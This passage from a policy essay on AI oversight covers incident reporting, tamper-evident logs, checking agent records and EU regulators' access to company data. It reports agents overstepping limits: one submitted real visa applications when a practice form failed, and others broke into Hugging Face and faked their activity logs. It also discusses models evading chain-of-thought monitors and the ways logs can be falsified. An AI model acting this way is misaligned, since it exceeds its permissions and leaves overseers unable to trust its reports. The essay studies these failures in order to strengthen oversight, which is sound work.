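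GovAI's proposal to require AI developers to report near misses is a good one, because near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's testing. When a practice version of a US government form failed to load, a model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. A count of serious harms would leave this case out, even though the case shows the same tendency to work around an obstacle as the more damaging ones.

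Such a system would be harder to run for AI than for aviation. Pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, but an agent's near miss may be recorded in a log that no one reads. There are also many thousands of pilots, so one can report anonymously, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a report detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company wrote it.

The number of reports could also become unmanageable. Suppose customers run 100 million agent sessions a day, and a permission check blocks a forbidden action in one of every 10,000 sessions. That would be 10,000 possible near misses a day. A regulator could ask for totals by type and full accounts of only the new or especially dangerous cases, but the company would then decide which cases qualified.

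A successful near-miss system would also increase the total number of reports. Officials and journalists who treated the increase as a sign of growing danger would punish the companies that reported most honestly.

### Pooling complaints to find a pattern

People who use AI, or are affected by its decisions, can report problems too. Rejected applicants may each suspect bias without being able to prove it, but their complaints together may show a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test that checks whether a group accounts for a much larger share of the complaints than of the people who dealt with the system.

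Take the supermarket's hiring tool again, and suppose 5% of applicants have Turkish names. A charity collects complaints and wants an alarm if these applicants clearly account for more than 10% of complaints, twice their expected share. It is watching ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them.

One version of the test works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with €1. Each complaint from someone with a Turkish name multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If people with Turkish names make up exactly 10% of complaints, the bet is fair:

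0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €100 is at most 1%, so the charity raises an alarm if the gambler reaches €100. With ten groups, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. The table shows what happens if 30% of complaints come from people with Turkish names.

| Complaints so far | From people with Turkish names | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
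| 10 | 3 | €3.28 |
| 20 | 6 | €10.76 |
| 30 | 9 | €35.31 |
| 40 | 12 | €115.83 |

The charity would raise the alarm by the 40th complaint. It can check after every complaint while keeping the risk of a false alarm at or below 10%, which it could not do with an ordinary statistical test. The published method also adjusts the size of the bet as complaints arrive.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They covered 29 age and sex groups and again set the alarm at twice the expected share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. This is a good result, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

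Some groups may report harm more readily than others, so an alarm does not prove that the tool discriminates. If people with Turkish names are at most 25% more likely than average to report a given harm, and they are over-represented twofold in the reports, their risk is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If a campaign has made them twice as likely to report, the same alarm could occur with no extra risk. The charity would then need other evidence, such as the results of sending in identical CVs under different names.

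The charity also has to know the share of applicants with Turkish names, which perhaps only the supermarket knows. A tool that treats every group equally badly would not set off the alarm. Someone could flood the system with false complaints, and asking for proof of each application to prevent this would discourage some real victims.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that pooling complaints makes them useful. They contrast the US vaccine database, where officials look for patterns across reports, with a government database of complaints about banks. The banks must answer each complaint, but the researchers know of no new law or enforcement action that resulted from analysing the complaints together.

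Social media pooled some of the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery. Users shared funny or alarming replies, and likes and reposts showed how many others had the same problem. An undramatic fault that affects only a few people is unlikely to spread this way. The researchers know of no public system in mainstream use that pools complaints about a specific AI product.

It is not obvious who should collect complaints about an AI model. A provider could compare complaints with its logs and fix the model, but it could also ignore an embarrassing result. An outside charity would be more independent, but it could not see the logs or change the model. A large customer is a promising compromise because it knows how many people use the software and can put pressure on the vendor. For example, a hospital could collect its doctors' complaints about note-taking software.

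### Candour and liability

A company that writes a frank incident report may be writing evidence against itself. Suppose the maker of the emergency-call software learns in March that the software ranks chest pain too low, a manager postpones the fix, and a patient dies in April. A full report would describe the fault, the March warning and the manager's decision. Other companies could use it to check their own software and how they handle warnings, but the patient's widow could also use it to show that the company had known about the danger.

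Hoefer points out that the details most useful for prevention, such as what engineers knew and when, are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The company's lawyers would therefore prefer that it report only that the software "produced an incorrect ranking".

A safe harbour would reduce this fear by limiting how others can use a report against the company. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours for early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme.

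The objection is that broad protection could leave the widow without compensation and give the company less reason to fix faults promptly. A company could also report a problem mainly to gain immunity.

As a compromise, US aviation law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but leaves the underlying facts available. An equivalent rule for AI would keep a company's incident report out of court, while a plaintiff's lawyer could still demand the company's logs and emails. This seems fairer than full immunity. But if the report also stayed secret, the lawyer might not know that the relevant emails existed.

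The case for immunity is much stronger for near misses, because no victim would lose a claim. A trial scheme could copy the aviation rules and protect companies that report an accidental near miss within ten days, but not those that hide one or let the same fault recur.

Immunity might not be enough, since a company that stays silent also avoids bad publicity. IAPS suggests that developers could pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Developers would then lose money by staying silent, but only if whoever holds the deposit can find out that a report is missing.

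## Can an overseer trust records that the company holds?

An overseer usually has to rely on records from the company it is investigating, and these can mislead in four ways. Suppose an auditor asks the hospital for a month of its agent's glove orders. The agent's software may have failed to log an order. Somebody may have changed an entry from 40 packs to 4. The hospital may hand over only part of the log. Or the auditor may misread a complete and accurate log, for example by assuming that 40 packs meant 400 boxes when it meant 4,000.

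All four of these problems can happen without anyone being dishonest. For example, Anthropic's first search missed an incident because an AI agent overlooked a set of transcripts. But a company with something to hide could exploit any of them. Cryptography is very good at exposing changed entries and can help to expose missing files, but it can't show that the software logged every event or that the auditor has understood the log.

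### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the text should produce a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on the whole log up to that point. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent sessions, credits the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed it in 1991 for time-stamping documents.

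Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. To get each hash, we multiply the previous hash (or zero for the first entry) by 10, add the number of packs ordered, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The table shows three orders and what happens if somebody later changes the second one from 40 packs to 4.

| Order | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
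|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 packs | 20 | 20 packs | 20 |
| 2 | 40 packs | 46 | 4 packs | 10 |
| 3 | 15 packs | 87 | 15 packs | 18 |

If the forger changes only the number of packs, the auditor recalculates the second hash and gets 10, but the log still shows 46. If the forger also replaces 46 with 10, the third hash no longer matches. The forger therefore has to recalculate every later hash, and the last one becomes 18. An auditor who received the original last hash, 87, on the day of the third order would see that the log had changed.

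The auditor needs that earlier copy because anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and produce a consistent new chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents are allowed to do, acknowledges that only a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. The toy version is also easy to fool, because an order for 137 packs would give the same hash as one for 40. Cryptographers designed real hash functions, such as SHA-256, to make such a match practically impossible to find.

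### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

To check a single order with a hash chain, the auditor may have to go through a long stretch of the log. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. With three orders, the software first hashes each one to get A, B and C. It then hashes A and B together to get AB. Since C is left over, the software can hash it with a copy of itself to get CC. It then hashes AB and CC together to get the root, a single hash for the whole log.

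Suppose the auditor already has the root and wants to check the order for 40 packs. The hospital sends that order along with A and CC. The auditor hashes the order to get B, combines it with A to get AB, combines that with CC, and compares the result with the root. If the hospital had changed 40 to 4, B and AB would be different, and the result wouldn't match the root. The hospital doesn't have to send the other two orders, which would help protect privacy if the entries were about patients.

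With three entries this saves almost nothing, but each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs only one more hash. According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach showed that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events. The same structure already protects billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### What tamper-evident logs cost

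*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines both methods. It logs the action an agent proposed, the safety checks it went through, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It groups the events into batches of 100, links each batch's root to the one before, and publishes the result on a public blockchain. A company that later withheld an entire batch would leave a visible gap.

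Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or almost $6,900 on Ethereum itself. This cost depends on the number of roots, not the number of events, so at the cheaper rate a provider that logged a billion events a day could publish one root a minute for about $3.30 a day. An intruder who took over the provider's computers could then rewrite at most the last minute of existing entries without contradicting a published root. However, the intruder could falsify every entry logged after the takeover.

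To test the system, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. With the Merkle tree added, the system caught every change. The researchers also created two versions of the log that split partway through, as a company might to show two regulators different histories. Each version was consistent by itself, and only the published roots exposed the false one.

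A regulator probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it most useful when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to trust. A company could send each root to its regulator instead.

Tamper-evident logs can also be compatible with the duty to delete personal data. The *aiAuthZ* design erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor could prove that the software made a decision and what the outcome was, but could no longer read the details. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances.

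### A sealed log can still be false

If the software leaves out an order, or logs 4 packs when the agent ordered 40, the hashes of the logged entries will still match. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its software, then made the software falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

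Records can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends three, the program refuses them and asks for one, but logs neither the refused reply nor the refusal. In one study, the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls for this and one similar reason. Most programs in the study had far fewer gaps, but SWE-agent's records showed no sign that anything was missing.

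Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether each record had been altered. The people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The best model flagged 49% and 5%, respectively. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals.

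Dai and colleagues also examined 16 programs for running agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. This matters because agents can falsify their own records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs.

### Comparing records from different writers

The best check on a company's log is a record that someone else kept of the same events. The glove supplier's website would show an order for 40 packs regardless of what the hospital's log showed, and the provider's servers would hold the model's request to place the order.

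Dai and colleagues tested this approach by keeping a second log outside the agent's software. It covered every message to and from the model, every process the software started and every file it changed. They compared the two logs to find events missing from the software's log and entries in it that matched no event in the second log. In a test with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It found no false entries in the 84 unaltered records, but it found real gaps in 15 of them.

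The second log needed about as much storage as the records it checked. Recording only the model's messages would have taken less space but made tampering easier to hide. In one experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to "passed" before the model saw it, so the model's messages and the agent's record both contained the false result. The log of processes still showed the real result, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

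The results are impressive, but the tasks were all coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the second log themselves. A company that controlled both logs could falsify both. The model provider's records can sometimes help. Its stored copies of 708 model calls matched the researchers' log exactly. Such records wouldn't help an overseer investigating the provider's own evaluations, because the provider would also be running the agent. The most independent evidence would then come from whoever the agent had affected, such as Hugging Face.

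*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a company's own log can never be enough to prove some claims. Imagine two firms that each claim a person approves every email their agent sends outside the firm. Their logs are identical and show an approval for every email they list. But the second firm's agent also sent an unapproved email that nobody logged. An auditor who reads only the logs cannot tell the two firms apart and so should not confirm either claim. Adding signatures or a hash chain to the logs wouldn't help.

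But a single unapproved email refutes the claim, as long as the auditor has a complete record of approvals. If the approval records for that day have been lost, the auditor cannot tell whether the email broke the rules. Zhao therefore recommends that the auditor and the company agree beforehand on the exact rule, the period, the records that would settle the question and who writes each one.

The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would make such comparisons easier. It recommends sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which could keep a record the agent doesn't write. It also recommends that companies set up a channel through which affected outsiders can send them information.

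### Was it the agent?

Matching two records is useful only if the overseer can tell whose actions they describe. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's signed log shows that its agent sent three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The mail server could settle this if it recorded which program had sent each message.

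If the hospital's agent uses the clerk's login, the supplier can't tell the agent from the clerk either. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own short-lived login. The identity system, which issues logins and permissions, would then record when the agent signed in. An investigator could match that record with the order on the supplier's website and the model call on the provider's servers.

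This works less well in the most serious cases. An agent that steals somebody's password will appear under that person's name in every outside log. On the German wiki, where agents chose their own names, the researchers had only circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's until the company confirmed it. GovAI wants policymakers to require more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent.

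Outside logs also expire, typically after 90 days according to TechRadar. With that limit, investigators would have had six days to save the evidence after OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. Logs of the breach by Google's Gemini model would already have been gone when Google confirmed it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Suppose logs from three companies all show that the hospital's agent split a €9,000 order in two, and that this avoided the €5,000 cap. They still don't show whether the agent was trying to avoid the cap or was splitting the order by product. The model's written reasoning is often the best available evidence of intent, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

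Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen, and a test for each:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers can plant a hint in the question and, if it changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse as expected.
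- The model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse.

Written reasoning became less dependable in some of the newest models in 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra could also do far more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones.

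OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. They therefore don't mean that Astra usually hides its motives. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. Monitoring also depends on whether anyone reads the reasoning, and outside testing in 2026 found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring.

There is also good evidence that models' explanations of their own behavior contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked AI models to predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations. With the most useful explanations, the predicting models corrected about a third of their wrong predictions. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can give different explanations when run twice on the same input, so a single explanation shouldn't be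 treated as definitive.

An overseer should also ask what kind of text it has received. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw reasoning from the provider's summary of it and from the explanation shown to users. If the agent wrote "this may break the cap, but I'll try it" in its raw reasoning, a summary might include only the fact that it had divided the order, which would be true but would leave out the most important evidence.

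Even the raw text is easy to misread. Li and colleagues had a panel of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of security flaws as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The panel was given the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and the right answer, but it chose the right grade only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing "correct". In one case, all three models accepted a technical-sounding but wrong explanation that two human reviewers rejected.

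Written reasoning is therefore most useful as a lead. If an agent wrote that it was splitting the order to avoid the cap, an investigator could rerun the task without the cap and see whether the agent still split the order. Anthropic did something similar when it edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript. An outside overseer would need access to the model to run such tests.

### What Cruise left out

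A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows how a company can hold good records and still give regulators a misleading account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

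The car had recorded all of this on video. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and published. Cruise's staff planned to show regulators the video and let it "speak for itself". But connection problems disrupted three of the meetings, including the one with NHTSA, and the staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. When the video played properly for city officials that afternoon, they noticed the dragging and asked about it, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report.

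Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on the day after the crash. Less than an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of what happened after the crash. A second report, filed ten days after the crash, left it out too. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal had checked for updates before filing that report, but nobody had said the dragging needed to be added.

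NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise first included the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 2 November.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations. It also admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions to avoid prosecution, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The law firm had found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators in the meetings, but the criminal charge concerned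 the written report.

Cruise's video was powerful evidence because it showed the harm, and anyone could understand it in under a minute. A regulator who received 50 million gigabytes of agent logs could easily miss something just as serious. If Cruise's approach were acceptable, an AI company could disclose an incident merely by including it somewhere in those logs. Regulators should therefore ask for both the raw records and a written account that the company is responsible for the accuracy of.

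### Fines under the AI Act

The EU AI Act penalises misleading accounts even if the underlying incident broke no rule. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

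The maximum fines are lower for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Article 99 allows fines of up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A maker of hiring software with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €20 million.

Both provisions cover answers to a request, so a company that volunteers a vague report may not have broken them, though a report that the Act requires is subject to its own rules. Regulators have good reason to follow up a voluntary disclosure with specific written questions, as the AI Office did with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the company's answers then leave out something as important as the dragging in San Francisco, it can be fined for the omission.

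## Who outside the company can see the records?

The European Commission can fine an AI company for giving it a misleading answer, but the company usually holds the records needed to discover that the answer is misleading. Regulators, auditors, researchers and courts have obtained some access to such records. The table gives one example of each.

| Outsider | Basis | What the access covers | Who chose the material | What they can publish |
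|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, asking about the 2026 break-ins | AI Act | Written answers and documents | The Commission wrote the questions; OpenAI and Anthropic prepared the answers | Its decisions, without confidential details |
| METR, investigating the Hugging Face breach | Agreement with OpenAI | Agents' transcripts and messages | OpenAI defined the incident's dates | A report, with OpenAI's redactions |
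| Stanford, Oxford and METR, studying how people use Claude | Agreement with Anthropic | Descriptions of clusters of conversations | The researchers wrote the questions; Anthropic drew the samples | Their findings, after a limited review by Anthropic |
| The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI | Court order | 20 million ChatGPT conversations without identifying details | Random sampling | Nothing outside the court process |

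### What European regulators can demand

Article 21 is the only one of the AI Act's main information powers that mentions logs. *Article 21 Cooperation with Competent Authorities*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give a national authority access to the system's automatic logs on a reasoned request. If the log still existed, the inspector in the hiring case could therefore see the applicant's actual score instead of relying on the toolmaker's account of it. But like the duty to keep logs, this duty covers only logs under the provider's control. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postponed Article 21 and other rules to December 2027 or August 2028.

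*Article 74* gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data, as far as they need this for their work. The inspector could check whether the training data contained hardly any successful applicants with Turkish names. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient. None of this material would show what the tool did to a particular applicant.

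The toolmaker may also be unable to explain a score that came from another company's model. Under Article 75, an inspector who has tried everything else can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information about the model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires providers to write, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That probably covers transcripts, but a provider could argue that a summary is enough. If the replies are inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through a programming interface and may also ask for source code. They could run a similar test to see whether the model breaks out again. The result would be good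 evidence of the model's tendencies, but it would not show which websites the model had entered in June.

The strongest powers are in the new Article 75a, which covers most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. AI Office officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also inspect remotely, which matters for American companies. But these powers concern AI systems, and the Hugging Face breach came out of an evaluation of models, so OpenAI could dispute whether they cover those transcripts.

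### The Commission's first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on what companies offered. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, published by The Decoder, reported in May that OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents providers of these models in the EU. A legal summary on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. The 24 August date is more likely to be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported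 on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them.

Most of those companies were probably asked about copyright rather than rogue agents. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

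The letters' title, "Simple request for information", is confusing because a company can decline to answer a simple request under Article 75a, although it can be fined if it chooses to answer and the answer is false. Under Article 91, however, a provider of a general-purpose model must supply what the Commission requests. According to Mondaq, ignoring an Article 91 request can lead to the same fine as giving a misleading answer.

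In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding ones, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

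Both companies have replied. In December a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January, and said it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the companies' pre-test risk assessments would be important evidence, as would the transcripts of what the agents did.

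A company's answer is weaker evidence than a log because the company can be sincerely wrong. If the Commission had asked Anthropic on 30 July how many incidents there had been, an honest answer would have been three, because Anthropic had not yet found the fourth. The Commission could have discovered the mistake only by searching the files itself.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three campaign groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The objection is fair, but giving the AI Office OpenAI's 50 million gigabytes of records would achieve little unless the office also had the computing power and staff to search them.

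The public may learn very little from any of this, because officials have to protect confidential information. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, but its 60 experts have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators who learned the most about the Hugging Face breach had no legal powers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security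 company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

OpenAI could redact METR's report, which opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they know the investigators didn't consider it important. Such a statement adds no burden, and every audit agreement should allow the auditor to publish one or to say publicly that it cannot.

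OpenAI's choice of dates was a more serious limit. The version of the report published by Redwood Research covers 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. But the first warning signs came in May, outside both periods, and they matter a great deal for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach.

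METR has since set out what a fuller investigation would need, according to The Decoder. Investigators should be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run all the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, and use a model to search the training data for similar incidents. An even more thorough investigation would remove part of the training data and check whether a model trained on the rest still misbehaved. This is the best way to test whether the removed data caused the behaviour, but retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller one.

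Anthropic's staff assembled the transcripts for METR's investigation of the company's incidents. If they had again overlooked the files containing the fourth incident, METR could have read everything it received and still counted three. Before requesting transcripts, an auditor should ask for a list of all evaluation runs and compare it with a separate record, such as the bills for computing time. Anthropic has encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews of their own transcripts, but a company that does this alone could also overlook files.

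The White House accord sets a December deadline for companies to hire an outside auditor, but being hired does not in itself entitle the auditor to see any records. Unless the administration also specifies which records auditors must see, each company can settle this in its contract with the auditor. Two companies could both meet the deadline even if one let its auditor read transcripts of break-ins and the other shared only its policy on break-ins.

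Financial auditing offers a better model. The company pays its auditor there too, but UK law, for example, gives the auditor a right to see the company's books at all times. The EU is working on part of the problem. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent and how qualified outside evaluators of the most capable models should be. But independence is of limited use without access, because even an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI can't find an incident that happened in May if its agreement begins in June.

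### What researchers can get

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to see usage records. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. That right would cover a chatbot only if the Commission had designated the service as one of these.

Researchers can use what companies choose to release, mostly statistics and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. They can also collect conversations themselves. WildChat offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish their conversations. Anyone can read the full text and check another researcher's conclusions. But people who know that strangers will read their messages are less likely to ask about a medical symptom or a failing marriage, so WildChat is a poor measure of how often people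 bring such problems to a chatbot.

Donated conversations avoid part of this problem because they took place before the donor heard of the study. ChatGPT users can download their history, and people in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. A researcher could also interview the donors, which even the provider rarely does. For example, the man who resigned by text message could tell a researcher that he regretted it, while his conversation would show only that he was pleased with the advice.

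Donors are not a random sample, though. People with a bad experience may be especially keen to take part, and others may delete their most embarrassing conversations before donating. Donations are therefore better for studying how a harm develops than for estimating how common it is. They also contain details about people who never agreed to take part, such as the man's boss.

A secure room could give researchers access to a provider's whole collection without letting them take any of it away. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on the medical records of tens of millions of patients in England, works this way. Researchers write their analysis program using made-up records. The system then runs the program where the real records are stored. Trained staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them to the researchers. The system publishes a list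 of the programs people have run.

An AI provider could do the same with conversations. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives tenants wrong advice about withholding rent. They would write instructions for a model to find and grade such advice, and test them on made-up chats. The provider's computers would then run the instructions on every relevant conversation and release only the totals. The researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot controlled only the questions, but an independent body working in a secure room could also draw the samples, run the analysis and decide which results to release.

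The grading model in the tenants example may work well on made-up chats but badly on real ones. Someone outside the company would have to read a few hundred of the real conversations to check its grades. A secure room can allow this under supervision, but then it no longer keeps every conversation hidden from human readers.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

A court can force a company to share its records. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to save new conversations ended that September.

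The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. After the two sides settled on 20 million, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

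In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered the other conversations relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Those conversations are also needed to measure how common copying was, since 2,000 conversations with copied articles would be 0.01% of 20 million but 10% of 20,000. The publishers also could not check OpenAI's search without seeing what it had left out.

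Wang relied on three safeguards. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from it. A protective order restricts who can see the conversations and how they can use them. The publishers can't give the conversations to their reporters.

The safeguards are reasonable for a lawsuit, but removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. A neighbour may easily recognise somebody who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce. The users also had no say. Most of them had nothing to do with the dispute, and many wrote their messages before the publishers sued in December 2023.

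Safety overseers gain little directly from the case. Even if the lawyers found thousands of conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusions, the protective order would prevent them from sending these to a regulator. But the case is a precedent for an outsider receiving full conversations that the company did not select.

### Four objections to sharing

*User privacy* is the most serious objection to sharing conversations, and a secure room is the best answer to it. But the room needs rules, because totals that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a researcher asks how many applicants to a supermarket mentioned depression in their CVs, and the answer is six. The researcher then repeats the question without the people who applied on 3 March, and the answer is five. Anyone who knows that only one person applied that day learns that this person's CV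 mentioned depression. The staff who check the results therefore have to compare each one with earlier answers, or the system has to add noise, as differential privacy does.

Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the records of the 2026 break-ins. Those transcripts came from evaluations and training, where an AI company had set the task and no customer was talking to the model. Some transcripts contain data that agents took from their victims, but the company can mask that data before an auditor reads the rest.

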